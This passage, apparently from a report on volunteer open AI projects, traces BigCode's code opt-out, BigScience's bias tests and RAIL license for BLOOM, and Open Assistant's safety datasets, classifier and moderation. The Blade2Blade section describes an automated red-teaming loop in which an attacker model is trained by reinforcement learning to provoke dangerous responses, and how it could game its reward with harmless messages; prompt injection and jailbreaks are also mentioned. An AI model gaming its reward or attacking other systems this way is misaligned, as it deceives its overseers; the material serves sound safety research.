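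Few people asked BigCode to remove their code. Nine had done so by the end of October 2022, through an earlier form, and 44 by the time BigCode prepared StarCoder's data. Before training StarCoder 2, BigCode announced the new dataset on social media and gave programmers until November 20, 2023, to object. It then removed 1,561 projects belonging to 91 users and organizations, the latest published figures.

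BigCode consulted 50 people, mostly in North America and Europe, through interviews and workshops. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their openly licensed code, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out, though they liked having the choice. This is some evidence that programmers did not mind, but the people consulted were already involved in discussions of data rights or open research. A great many programmers must never have heard of The Stack, and so cannot opt out of it.

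Some who did opt out objected that BigCode should have asked for permission first. Others wanted payment, worried about legal liability if a model reproduced their code, or had left personal data in it. Programmers with popular projects, who were thought to be good candidates for the opt-out, may also benefit least from it. Permissive licenses allow others to copy their projects, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that BigCode had difficulty finding and removing the copies.

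The tool also needs continuing work, unlike a filter run once. BigCode planned to update The Stack about every three months. By May 2023, people had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times. Its terms require them to switch to the latest version, but BigCode would have trouble checking whether they do.

### What money and a narrower scope changed

Money is the obvious explanation for BigCode's better filter. Without the $39,000, the team would have had to find volunteers for more than 4,000 hours of tedious labeling. BigScience had trouble finding a named lead for each language at its hackathon, let alone people to label thousands of files. Paid staff also mattered, because somebody had to choose the platform, write instructions, check the labels and train the detector.

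Time may have mattered as much. BigScience had to have its data ready for one large training run on a borrowed machine. BigCode's sponsors supplied the computing power, and the project trained a small model before the large one. It could release SantaCoder with a crude filter, find out what the filter missed, and improve it a few months later. BigScience's pattern filter was about as good as BigCode's first one, and arguably covered more types of data, but BigScience had no second round in which to improve it.

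BigCode also had an easier problem. Its detector had to find names in code and in the English discussions around it, and the team removed discussions in other languages because the detector would not have worked well on them. Muliwai was supposed to find names in dozens of languages. If each of the 13 languages in BigScience's web text had needed as many paid labels as BigCode bought, the labels would have cost about $500,000. This is a crude estimate, since some of what a detector learns from one language carries over to others. Hugging Face could have paid annotators for BigScience directly, as it later did for BigCode, but probably not on that scale for a single filter.

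## BigScience: testing BLOOM for bias and licensing its use

BigScience planned to test BLOOM for bias and gave the job to a working group on bias, fairness and social impact. The group was to standardize a set of tests for a model's biases and risks, focusing on how the model would affect people in real use. It had one chair, Aurélie Névéol of the French research agency CNRS, and listed 46 members. Other groups tried to control how people used BLOOM after its release, through an ethical charter and a license that prohibits certain uses.

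BigScience published bias results for only two of BLOOM's 46 languages. A much broader test that grew out of the project appeared in 2025, almost three years after the model.

### Why English bias tests do not carry over

Many bias tests compare sentences, including CrowS-Pairs, a well-known English test made up of nearly identical sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype about a group, and the other replaces that group with a different one. If a model regularly rates the stereotyped sentence as more likely, it has probably learned the stereotype from its training data.

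Talat, Névéol and colleagues (2022) explained in *You Reap What You Sow* why the obvious plan of translating such tests into BLOOM's other languages would not work well. Twelve of the paper's 16 authors were on the bias group's member list.

Stereotypes differ between cultures. The idea that parental leave is for mothers is a stereotype in the United States but not in Sweden, where both parents share the leave. A translated test therefore measures American prejudices and may miss local ones. Discrimination can also depend on several things at once. In India, people of the same caste may have very different experiences because of their class or gender.

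Grammar also makes bias tests hard to translate. Many English tests check whether a model associates "he" or "she" with a certain job. That is impossible in a language without gendered pronouns, even if its speakers hold the same prejudices about jobs. Other languages mark gender in the job title itself. Machine translation adds errors and possibly its own biases, while good human translation takes time and skill.

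BLOOM's design also made it harder to test with CrowS-Pairs, which was made for models that fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it. BLOOM predicts text from left to right. Researchers can change how they calculate the score, but then they don't know whether the original evidence for the test's validity still applies.

Talat and colleagues also distinguished between a model that portrays a group unfairly and one that works worse for some people, such as speakers of a less common dialect. Sentence pairs can reveal only the first problem. A good score might do harm by creating a "veneer of fairness" over continuing discrimination. They recommended that researchers state whom a test is meant to protect, document who wrote it, cover more than gender, and involve people who know the culture.

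This was good advice, but it made the group's own job much bigger. The evaluation groups had planned to list existing tests in a spreadsheet and choose a few good ones. Following the advice meant writing new tests in dozens of languages. Talat and colleagues presented their paper at BigScience's closing workshop on May 27, 2022. By then, the group had a careful analysis of the problem but no multilingual test for bias.

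Most other developers had done less. Talat and colleagues listed two dozen of the largest language models and found bias evaluations by the developers for only seven. Two of the seven were EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, for which the researchers cited only papers about the training data, not tests of the models.

### What BigScience tested on BLOOM

BigScience held a hackathon to put its chosen tests into a common format, inspired by EleutherAI's testing program. In *Social Context of LLMs*, Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) believed the result was the first multilingual test suite of its kind. The suite was still in development when they wrote on June 28, 2022, shortly before BigScience released BLOOM in early July. The paper describes the bias tests as "positive-only", meaning that a test can expose a serious bias but cannot show that a model is free of bias, even of the types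 the test covers.

BigScience's main paper on BLOOM reports bias results for English and French. The team used a revised version of CrowS-Pairs and a French counterpart that Névéol had helped create. In both languages, BLOOM gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in close to 50% of the pairs, which is the score for a model that favors neither sentence.

BLOOM's average score near 50% is weak evidence that the model is unbiased. The team had to adapt the test to BLOOM's design, which raises the doubt about validity that Talat and colleagues had described. An average near 50% can also hide a preference for stereotypes about one group and against stereotypes about another. BigScience acknowledged that a stronger assessment would need other measures and all of the model's languages. Sentence pairs also don't show what happens when, for example, an employer uses the model to summarize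 job applications, which is closer to the real-world harm in the group's scope. BigScience used an existing test in two languages instead of the broader set it had planned.

### Four years to finish SHADES

Some participants kept working on their own test, SHADES, a dataset of stereotypes for testing language models in many languages. According to *For a Human-Centered AI* (2025), a magazine article from Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute that took part, the work began within BigScience four years earlier. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who had also helped lead work on BigScience's last-minute privacy filter, led the project.

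Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) report in *SHADES* that they started with 20 speakers of eight languages and recruited more, for a total of 43 native and fluent speakers of 16 languages. The contributors wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived. They translated each one into English, which they all spoke, and from English into the other languages. Then they marked the regions where people would recognize it. One contributor added "kids are pure at heart" in Hindi, and others marked it as recognized in more than 30 regions.

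The finished dataset has 304 stereotypes from 37 regions. It also has 443 contrasting statements, such as "Girls like blue" to set against "Boys like blue". Everyone who wrote or labeled the statements is among the paper's 55 authors.

Mitchell and colleagues do not say how long each stage took, but they describe several slow ones. The contributors had to agree on what counted as a stereotype, and they discussed difficult translations as a group. They had hoped to generate contrasts automatically from templates, as researchers do in English, by replacing one group's name with another. This often produces bad grammar in other languages. "Les femmes sont gentilles" means "Women are nice" in French, but replacing *femmes* with *hommes* (men) also requires changing *gentilles* to *gentils*. The contributors therefore decided to write the contrasts by hand, and those with some training in linguistics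 built templates afterwards. They also no longer had a supercomputer booking to force an early finish, which delayed the dataset but probably improved it.

To measure bias, the team took a stereotype and a contrast that begin with the same words, and compared how likely a model thought each ending was:

bias score = (log P(S | B) ÷ |S|) − (log P(C | B) ÷ |C|)

B is the shared beginning, S is the ending of the stereotype, and C is the ending of the contrast. Dividing by |S| and |C|, the lengths of the endings, stops a longer ending from scoring worse just because it has more words. For example, if a model completes "Nail polish is for" with "girls" 30% of the time and "boys" 10% of the time, and each word counts as one unit, the score is log 0.3 − log 0.1, or about 1.1. A positive score means the model favours the stereotype, and a negative score means it favours the contrast.

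The team tested 13 models from several developers, including BLOOM, and found that bias varied with the model, the language and the type of stereotype. They give detailed gender results in English and Chinese for two model families, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Meta's Llama 3. The smallest Qwen2 model averaged 0.1 on Chinese statements about males, while the largest averaged 0.43 on Chinese statements about females. For BLOOM, they compared types of bias in pairs, such as gender and age, and found a significant difference in 69% of the pairs in English and 44% in Marathi. These percentages measure how often BLOOM's bias differs between types, not how strong it is.

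BigScience participants began SHADES during the project, and a larger group finished it after the project had ended. Hugging Face led that group, which included new partners such as Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. About a quarter of the SHADES authors had been on the bias group's list, and the testing code is still in BigScience's GitHub account. SHADES came far too late to influence BLOOM's training or release. Of the languages BLOOM was trained on, it covers English, French and only about half a dozen others, all widely spoken. The team names Sub-Saharan Africa as a region still to be added.

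Other researchers now use the dataset, though it often needs adapting. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) applies a stricter test, which requires that the group come before the description and that the rest of the sentence still make sense when the group changes. Only 194 of the stereotypes passed in English, and 158 in Chinese. The wider field has been slow to follow the bias group's advice. A survey, *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), found many studies using methods that critics consider error-prone, such as machine translation of English tests. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that testing still concentrates on a limited set of languages and that comparatively few experiments have tried to reduce bias in multilingual models.

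### An ethical charter by questionnaire

Testing can reveal that a model is harmful but can't stop people from using it harmfully. BigScience began with an ethical charter that stated its values. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022) describes three purposes for the charter. Contributors would commit to its values, working groups would base documents such as the license on it, and the project would promote those values among other researchers.

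Participants spent months on the text, alternating video meetings every two weeks with written comments. They settled on the values of inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. The drafters thought Western ethical theories such as utilitarianism were too focused on a single definition of values, so they borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different values can coexist even when they conflict.

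Akiki and colleagues recall that discussions of what the values meant became emotional, and that getting participants involved took a lot of effort. More joined in once there was a first draft to react to. BigScience adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for ethical debates but left less room to discuss individual points. Writing the charter suited volunteers because many people could comment on a short text without special equipment.

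The idea of harmony helped less when two values conflicted, as when openness was a reason to let anyone download BLOOM but responsibility was a reason to limit who could have it or how they could use it. The charter was also voluntary. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022) contrasts ethics, which people adopt by choice, with law, which is enforced through punishment. BigScience needed something closer to law for people who had never joined the project.

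### From values to use restrictions

The legal groups first considered a license that would ban commercial use. They dropped it because they found commercial use hard to define, and because making money often has little to do with causing harm. For example, such a license would let a hobbyist offer free medical advice from a model that makes up facts, while barring a company from charging for recipe translations.

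BigScience wrote a Responsible AI License (RAIL) for BLOOM, which lets people use, change and share the model, commercially or not, but forbids particular uses. According to Jernite, Talat and colleagues, the restrictions came partly from BLOOM's model card, a document that describes the model and how it should and shouldn't be used. The people writing the card had worked through likely misuses. The restrictions also drew on the opinions of participants from different fields, scientific evidence, and the draft of the European Union's AI Act, especially its lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. For example, the license forbids people to use BLOOM to exploit children, give medical advice or predict whether somebody will commit a crime. It also forbids them to publish the model's text without making clear that a machine wrote it.

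The license was supposed to work through a chain of agreements, in which anyone who passes on BLOOM or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. If a user breaks them, the licensor can claim a breach and demand that the user stop. The license also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but BigScience has no practical way to do that once the weights are on someone else's computer.

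Critics say such licenses are unenforceable, and BLOOM is a good example of why. Nobody has to report what they do with a downloaded model, and it is hard to prove which model wrote a given text. Software licenses usually rely on copyright, and it is unclear how far copyright protects a model's weights. BigScience also never became a legal entity and had largely disbanded by the time people could download the model, so a victim of misuse would not easily find anyone with the duty, money and legal standing to enforce the license. There is no publicly known case of anyone enforcing it.

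Supporters can answer that a license may prevent harm without a lawsuit. Jernite, Talat and colleagues wrote that they wanted to dissuade people from harmful applications. Companies with legal departments read licenses, and Akiki and colleagues mention that some found it harder to join BigScience because their lawyers had a strong say. A hospital's lawyers might well veto a diagnostic tool based on BLOOM. A scammer would ignore the license, so it probably works best on organizations that were already fairly careful.

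The other objection is that RAIL models are not open source. This is correct, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, does not accept licenses that exclude fields of use. BigScience's supporters usually speak of "open" or "open-access" models. In practice, a developer who combines several models or datasets may have to follow several lists of restrictions, some of them vague. A ban on "medical advice", for instance, might or might not rule out a program that explains hospital leaflets in simpler language.

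Stability AI and its partners soon adopted the approach, releasing the image generator Stable Diffusion under a similar license in August 2022, and BigCode wrote its own version for StarCoder. Adoption shows that developers found the license useful, perhaps because it let them publish a model and still object to its misuse, but not that users obeyed it.

BigScience also looked for legal advice beyond its members. In January 2022 it held a week-long hackathon with New York University's law school, where about 30 legal scholars answered the working groups' questions about copyright, licensing, privacy and other subjects. They wrote a playbook on the law in nine jurisdictions, including Brazil, China and South Africa. As with EleutherAI's reading groups, people could divide up the work and finish it in a short time.

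### A group that could raise questions

Another group, Social Impact Across Groups, was supposed to look at the project as a whole. Its 31 listed members were to help the other groups, share knowledge, propose general guidelines and identify questions that several groups had in common. The document describes it as "intended mostly as a meta-group where questions can be raised and discussed". The group had three chairs, but the document gave it no power to change a dataset, delay training or block a release, and left its current status blank.

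Its members did have some indirect influence. BigScience made decisions by consensus, and discussions were supposed to continue until participants had dealt with all major objections, so a member who objected to a plan could slow it down. Thomas Wolf, the project's main organizer, and Yacine Jernite, who led the work on the dataset, also belonged to the group, so its concerns could reach people with authority.

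But BigScience did not settle everything by consensus. In a few cases, the participants asked another core organizer to decide, and the date of the supercomputer booking was not open to discussion. The privacy group had a written mandate to clean the training data, but BigScience trained BLOOM without the group's tool, muliwai. A group with no mandate beyond discussion would probably not have done better. The social impact group is not known to have changed or delayed any decision, though members may have settled some matters informally in the project's closed chat.

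The organizers made each working group responsible for the social effects of its own decisions. They had reason to do so, because a separate group with a veto might have encouraged the others to leave ethics to it. As a compromise, they could have let the social impact group demand a written answer before training began. That would have taken little time and left a public record of the risks the project knowingly accepted.

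### After the closing workshop

Most of the organized work ended with the closing workshop in May 2022. Akiki and colleagues write that several groups went on to finish their tasks or discuss new ideas, and those on biomedical data and historical texts became separate projects. Part of the bias group kept working together on SHADES, but the social impact group has no known successor. At least three of its members, Jernite, Zeerak Talat and Arjun Subramonian, helped write a 2024 paper on evaluating the social impact of generative AI.

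In late 2022, some participants released BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained it on tasks such as answering questions, translating and summarizing, in the same 46 languages as BLOOM. They did not use RLHF, and they described no training in refusing dangerous requests or avoiding stereotypes. They released BLOOMZ under BLOOM's license, so the main safeguard against misuse was still the license's list of rules for users.

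Mitchell and colleagues later tested a smaller BLOOMZ model, with about 7 billion parameters, by asking it yes-or-no questions about the stereotypes in SHADES. When they asked whether it agreed with the values in a statement, it was among the models that most often disagreed. But when they asked whether it disagreed, it often answered no, implying agreement. A model that tends to say "no" to everything would respond the same way, so these answers are weak evidence of its biases. None of the five models they questioned consistently gave meaningful answers in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi or Marathi, four of the languages BigScience had deliberately included in BLOOM.

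## Open Assistant: safety tasks in a public issue tracker

BLOOMZ's developers relied mainly on a license to limit misuse. Some of Open Assistant's volunteers wanted software to help limit it too, so they built a classifier to check users' messages to the project's chatbot. They published the classifier and a dataset for training such models, and developers added a safety component to the chat service's code. There is no sign that the developers ever switched the component on for users, or that anyone published a test of its performance.

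### An open version of ChatGPT

Work on Open Assistant began in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Hahn, in *OpenAssistant*, an article for the German technology site heise, describes the developer Andreas Köpf and Yannic Kilcher, known for his YouTube videos about AI, as the driving force. LAION gave legal advice and served as the website's official address. Redmond AI supplied computers for training, and Stability AI and Hugging Face supplied computers to run the models, according to Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*.

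LAION's *Open-Assistant*, the front page of the project's code repository, describes the founders' plan to follow OpenAI's published steps for training a model on human feedback. Volunteers would write more than 50,000 requests with good answers and then rank answers for RLHF. The plan mentions keeping toxic text and personal data out of the training data, but it has no step for testing the finished assistant for harm.

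LAION's overview of the project stated speed as a principle: "We need to get the MVP out fast, while we still have momentum." An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version that works. The worry about losing momentum was reasonable, since the volunteers had come because of ChatGPT and might soon leave. The overview listed four main areas where people could help: writing and rating conversations, preparing datasets, training the models, and developing the website and the software behind it. Safety was not on the list, so volunteers who cared about it had to fit it into one of those areas.

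The project did give the people writing conversations some safety rules, which Kilcher and colleagues say drew on the idea of informed consent. The assistant should warn people about dangerous activities and admit its own weaknesses instead of refusing whole categories of requests, though it should still refuse illegal or highly inappropriate ones. The guidelines also told volunteers not to write requests that the assistant could only refuse, and not to try to jailbreak it (trick it into ignoring its purpose). This helped keep unpleasant material out of a public dataset, but it probably also left the dataset with few examples of the requests that a safety system most needs to recognize, so there was good reason to collect such examples separately.

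### From an issue to a merged change

Open Assistant's tracker labeled tasks by area, such as "website", "backend", "data" and "ml" (machine learning). Besides the usual task claiming and pull request review, LAION asked volunteers to keep each change small and run a formatting checker before submitting it. If a reviewer had a minor objection, the volunteer could open a new issue and address it later instead of delaying the change. The guide recommended that maintainers combine a pull request's commits into one when merging it, so the history shows the finished change and its author but not how the change developed.

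LAION's *Datasets* told volunteers who wanted to add a dataset to open an issue describing their proposal, upload the data to Hugging Face, and then send a pull request with a link to the issue. The data needed a permissive license and could not contain child sexual abuse material or private individuals' personal information.

The tracker was one of several places where people organized this work. A shared spreadsheet listed the datasets volunteers were preparing, and developers talked mostly on Discord, so a safety task could start and end without an issue number.

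### Issue 2044 and the Reddit confessions

The clearest safety task in the tracker is issue 2044, for an "augmented dataset for training safety models". Shahul ES, a volunteer, answered it with pull request 2045, which a maintainer merged on March 16, 2023. The description in *Reddit confessions dataset* (ES, 2023) is only a few lines long and does not mention who opened the issue.

GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single series, and these two have consecutive numbers, so nobody opened anything else between them. Most likely ES wrote both, and opened the issue because the rules for datasets required one. If so, one person proposed, claimed and did the work, and the issue never served to advertise it to other volunteers.

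ES used the same format as ProsocialDialog, an existing dataset of about 58,000 conversations. Kim, Yu and colleagues had noticed that chatbots tended to ignore troubling messages or agree with them, so they built the dataset to offer examples of better replies, based on short statements of social norms that they called rules of thumb. It also includes safety labels, such as "needs caution" and "needs intervention".

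ES built the new dataset of 14,805 examples from a public collection of a million Reddit confessions. *Prosocial Confessions*, the page where ES published data in this format under the username shahules786, shows an example in which a person admits lying to friends to get out of going to bars and restaurants. The label is "needs caution", and the rule of thumb is that you shouldn't lie to your friends. Each example also has a confidence score, about 0.87 in this case, so that people can leave out labels that score below a threshold they choose.

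According to *Prosocial Confessions*, a classifier trained on ProsocialDialog, not a person, assigned these labels. A safety model trained on the new data would therefore learn partly from the classifier's predictions, including its mistakes. The confidence score is of limited help because it comes from the same classifier, which may give a wrong label a high score.

The method can still be useful, since the confessions contain situations and wording that the original conversations lack. Automatic labels had helped BigCode's personal-data detector, but BigCode could check this on files that people had labeled. No comparable result exists for the confessions, so it is unclear whether they improved any safety model.

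The example also shows how broadly these volunteers understood safety. Someone who tells a white lie to avoid a night out is in little danger, and a chatbot that responded to every such message with a warning would soon become tiresome. The dataset's response field is also empty, so a model could learn from it which messages need care but not how to reply to them.

The published example also raises a small privacy problem because it links to the original post, which makes it easy to find the account that posted the confession. A collection of people's confessions fit awkwardly with the project's rules, which excluded private individuals' personal data, although the posts were already public and a Reddit username is not necessarily personal information.

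ES made a second dataset with safety labels, *prosocial-nsfw-reddit*, from Reddit posts that included sexual material. It has 1,502 examples, and its description contains only a standard note that more information is needed. shahules786 was the only contributor and uploaded it in three commits. Other people can download the dataset, but they would have to work out how ES chose and labeled the posts.

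### A parallel safety dataset

Some of the same people were also working on another LAION dataset, which had grown out of Open Assistant's working group. Six days before the maintainer merged ES's change, *THE OIG DATASET* (Nguyen, Suri and colleagues, 2023) announced this collection of about 43 million instructions for training chatbots, nearly all produced automatically. Ontocord, the company behind BigScience's unused privacy tool muliwai, released a safety dataset called OIG-moderation with it.

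LAION's *Open Instruction Generalist* shows that the second file of safety data, OIG-moderation, was about twice the size of the first. It also drew on ProsocialDialog, but added conversations in which people had tried to make Anthropic's models say harmful things, toxic comments rewritten as instructions, and artificial messages written as if by people with depression. The file was meant to train a model that labels each message with a category such as "hate" or "sexual content". Whoever ran a chatbot could then choose which labels to block, for example allowing sexual content but stopping requests for somebody's personal details. Nguyen and colleagues hoped to let these settings vary by place and even by user, though they doubted that the first version could do so.

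By then volunteers and companies in this network had trained at least seven safety models. ES had made three, a volunteer with the username SummerSigh three more, and the company Together one. Judging by their names, two of SummerSigh's models did the same job of predicting rules of thumb, one starting from Google's T5 language model and the other from the BART model. Training several small models helps find a good one only if somebody compares them, and the announcement included no comparison. Nguyen and colleagues warned that the models were still in development and did not represent the final safety system for LAION's chatbots.

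LAION and its partners also thought that researchers had studied toxicity and bias in language models at length, but that hardly anyone had documented or evaluated how the resulting safeguards performed in a public chatbot. They wanted to put safety research into such systems and test it there. Open Assistant was about to have a public chatbot, so it was an obvious place to try.

### Blade2Blade

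The classifier intended for Open Assistant's chat service came from the Blade2Blade project. LAION's *Blade2Blade* attributes the project to "The LAION-AI Safety Team". Beyond classifying messages, the team wanted to automate both red-teaming and blue-teaming, which means defending a system against red-team attacks. Anyone training a model could then add both to the process without needing experts or a group of testers.

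The plan used two models based on T5. One, called GoodT5, reads a message and predicts a safety label and some rules of thumb. The other, EvilT5, works in the opposite direction:

1. EvilT5 receives a safety label and some rules of thumb, and writes a message that a user might send.
2. The model under attack responds. It can be a chatbot or a classifier such as GoodT5.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts EvilT5 to write more of the messages that lead to dangerous responses.
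4. Further training then makes the attacked model better at handling those messages.

It is hard to tell when an attack has succeeded. Suppose EvilT5 has to write a message that needs intervention, and GoodT5 labels the result harmless. The label may be wrong, or EvilT5 may have failed to produce a dangerous message. If the software counts both cases as successful attacks, EvilT5 can earn rewards by writing harmless messages, and GoodT5 will then learn to flag them. A person or a separate, reliable model would have to tell the cases apart. LAION's short description of Blade2Blade does not explain how the team meant to do this.

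The team seems to have started with red-teaming and added defense later. LAION's description in SummerSigh's copy of the code mentions only red-teaming, and that copy consists entirely of notebooks, a format researchers use for experiments. The later package mentions both, but its example for users covers only the classifier, which takes a message and returns a prediction. The package is version 0.0.1, a download of about 7 kilobytes that fetches the trained model, which ES also published, from Hugging Face.

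The team delivered a classifier that other people could install. The automated contest between two models counts as dropped, since there is no known release of a trained EvilT5 or of a chatbot made safer by the contest.

Once its chatbot was running, Open Assistant could also have invited the more than 13,500 people who helped create its dataset to try to break the chatbot and report what they found. Red-teaming is easy to divide among volunteers. The guidelines had discouraged jailbreaks earlier, while people were writing both sides of the conversations and there was no model to attack. The project did ask contributors to rate the chatbot's answers with a thumbs up or down, and it recorded the ratings. Such ratings help improve a chatbot, but a thumbs down may mean that an answer was dangerous, wrong or boring.

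### The classifier in the chat service

Open Assistant opened its chatbot to the public on April 15, 2023, with a model based on the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Blade2Blade was not yet in place, but Stanley wrote in his announcement that day that the chat "will soon use blade2blade to mitigate harms".

LAION's code from around that time, preserved in another user's copy, has a safety folder inside the part that runs the chatbot. The folder contains a list of the software that the safety component needs, including one exact version of Blade2Blade and two common tools for building web services. The developers had evidently designed the classifier as a separate service that could receive a message and return a prediction. A second safety folder, at the top level of the repository, has its own list of required software.

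Once the chat service had a prediction, it could refuse to pass on a message labeled as dangerous, or pass the message on with the relevant rules of thumb to encourage a more careful answer. Kilcher and colleagues mention both possibilities in general terms when they write that "secondary models" could "filter or modify ill-suited user input".

They also write that Open Assistant's approach was "completely compatible" with adding such measures, which suggests that the classifier was not in use. Their paper covers models based on Falcon, which came out after the chatbot's launch, so they had time to report any safeguard that was already running and little reason to call it merely compatible. This evidence is indirect, and the developers may have turned the classifier on briefly or for some users. But there is no announcement that they did, and Stanley's "soon" is the last known statement about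 timing.

A T5 model of the size that Blade2Blade used has about 220 million parameters, less than one percent of the number in the chatbot. Checking each message would have taken little computing power, so computing demands probably do not explain the delay. Language may have been a bigger obstacle. T5 learned mostly from English text, while Open Assistant's volunteers wrote in 35 languages, with much of the data in Spanish. ES had trained another safety model on mT5, the multilingual version of T5, but the published Blade2Blade example uses the ordinary T5.

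False alarms would have been a problem in any language. If 10 of 1,000 messages were dangerous, a classifier that caught 9 of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones would flag 108 messages, 99 of them harmless. Somebody would have to decide whether that was acceptable and whether the chatbot should block flagged messages or only answer them more carefully. A higher threshold for flagging would produce fewer false alarms but miss more of the dangerous messages.

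To make that decision, the team needed to test the classifier on human-labeled messages from real users. LAION's page for the package gives no test results. Kilcher and colleagues used an existing toxicity detector, Detoxify, to check the moderation of the training data. Their main benchmarks cover tasks such as answering questions and writing code, so they offer little evidence about harm. They report that the trained models' answers were highly consistent with the guidelines, which is encouraging but doesn't replace a test with people who are trying to get a dangerous answer. They also thank Luke Thomas Kaiser for evaluating the models for bias.

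Kilcher and colleagues warned in their paper that the models might behave unsafely and were probably vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hidden or deceptive instructions take control of a model. They recommended the models for academic research only. This advice was useful to developers who downloaded a model, but it did little to protect users of the free chatbot, because anyone could log in without having heard of the paper.

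### The tasks together

The table lists the safety tasks recorded in the tracker, the code, Hugging Face or PyPI (Python's public package index). It may omit some that volunteers discussed only on Discord. All dates are approximate except that of the merged pull request.

| Task | Date | Proposed by | Done by | Linked change or code | Outcome | Last known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 2044: data for training safety models | March 2023 | Probably ES | ES | Pull request 2045 | Delivered; benefit not measured | Merged March 16, 2023 |
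| Labeled posts with sexual material | Early 2023 | Probably ES | ES | No known issue | Published without a description | Early 2023 |
| Safety classifier | Early 2023 | LAION's safety team | ES and probably others | Blade2Blade package | Delivered; no published test | 2023 |
| Automated attack and defense | Early 2023 | LAION's safety team | SummerSigh and ES, at least in part | Blade2Blade code | Dropped | 2023 |
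| Safety component for the chat service | By April 2023 | Not known | Not known | Safety folder in the chat code | Begun; no sign of public use | September 2023 at the latest |

Only the first task has a known issue number and merged change. For the others, the record is mostly finished files, so it is hard to tell who agreed to do what. No named person seems to have been responsible for adding the classifier to the public chatbot.

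### Two volunteers and a busy website

Two people, ES and SummerSigh, did most of the safety work that can be linked to an individual. Others were involved too, since Ontocord and Together worked on the related moderation data and models, and somebody wrote the code that connected Blade2Blade to the chat service, but the team was probably small. ES also did work unrelated to safety, contributing a collection of poems to LAION's other dataset.

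The website attracted more people from the start. Ecosyste.ms' *LAION-AI/Open-Assistant issues and pull requests* lists the 51 issues and pull requests numbered 50 to 100. Seven people opened the 17 labelled "website", which include requests for a dark mode and for a sign-up form that works when the user presses enter. None of the 51 mentions safety in its title or labels. Kilcher and Köpf opened 25 between them, so the founders' priorities strongly influenced what newcomers found to do.

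This count covers only the first weeks, when the volunteers had no chatbot to make safe and needed a website before they could collect any data, so it is not a fair measure of the whole project. Some work on the website also served safety, because volunteers used the site to report hateful or inappropriate messages. Still, a newcomer looking for a task in those weeks would have found many more about buttons and pages than about harm.

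Twelve issues in LAION's tracker that were still open in June 2024, all from the second half of 2023, concerned things such as training errors, loading messages and old chats that would not open. None was a safety task. Of nine pull requests still waiting in May 2024, five came from a program that proposes software updates for the website, and none of the nine concerned safety. It seems more likely that the few people who had been proposing safety work had stopped than that maintainers had ignored a backlog of it.

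In May 2024, the copy of OpenAssistant on the Chinese platform OpenI listed the top-level safety folder as last changed 11 months earlier, in about June 2023. The chat service's folder had last changed in about September, and the website's in about December. The website's last changes may have been part of closing the project, so active development of the safety folder and the website probably ended closer together than these dates imply.

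Safety work in that folder may have ended before June, perhaps soon after the chatbot launched in April. Several unrelated folders and the formatting checker's settings file also last changed about 11 months before the copy was made, so someone may only have reformatted the whole repository in June.

The code is still public. *LAION-AI/Open-Assistant*, a page on an index of tasks for beginners, gives August 17, 2024, as the date of the last update. The chat service no longer exists, but in July 2026 the index still listed 11 open tasks for newcomers, including adding a button to hide all chats.

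## Open Assistant: volunteer moderation and the end of the project

Only a few people worked on Open Assistant's safety classifier, but thousands helped moderate the conversations used to train its models. From January 2023, volunteers wrote these conversations on the project's website and checked one another's messages for spam, abuse and personal data. Other developers have since used the conversations to train their own models. Someone had to be on duty for as long as the site was open, which was one reason the founders closed the project in October 2023.

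### How volunteers built a conversation

A volunteer started each conversation with a prompt, such as a request for help with a physics problem. Other volunteers answered as the assistant, and others then replied as the user. A message could have more than one reply, so a prompt grew into a tree, and any path from the prompt to a later message was a valid conversation. When the project published its paper, the software's target was about nine messages per tree.

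Kilcher and colleagues divided the work into single steps. A volunteer could write a prompt, reply to or label a message, or rank several answers, and the project kept the work even if the volunteer never came back. This is close to what Benkler thought peer production needs, which is small pieces of work that software can combine with little effort.

Volunteers wrote so many prompts that the project held a lottery to decide which ones they would continue. In the first dataset, released in April 2023, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversation trees were single prompts that had not yet been drawn. Writing the assistant's replies was harder because a good answer often required research, so the site gave extra points for it.

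More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to that dataset. It has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Machines wrote 8,576 messages, and people wrote the rest. Only 10,968 conversation trees were complete, but they contained more than half the messages.

Several volunteers ranked each set of competing answers, and the software merged their rankings by a voting method called ranked pairs. It accepts the preferences shared by the most volunteers first and skips any that contradict those already accepted. For example, if two volunteers rank three answers A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, all three put A and B above C, and two of the three put A above B. The merged ranking is therefore A, B, C.

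### Safety rules for the assistant

Under the guidelines, the assistant had to warn people about risky subjects such as medicine, law and chemistry, and tell them not to act on its answer without a professional's opinion. It should not encourage violence or give out private information about other people. It should also withhold information that could be used for self-harm if there was a plausible suspicion that the person intended it. The volunteer therefore had to judge from the conversation whether a question about, for example, the maximum dose of a painkiller should be answered.

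People who ranked answers were supposed to put accuracy and helpfulness first, but also to mark down answers that lacked adequate warnings. Their rankings trained the project's reward model. For each pair of answers, training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the better answer scores 2 and the worse one 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 1.31, and training corrects the model more strongly. The reward model could therefore learn to give higher scores to answers with a safety warning only if the volunteers consistently preferred them.

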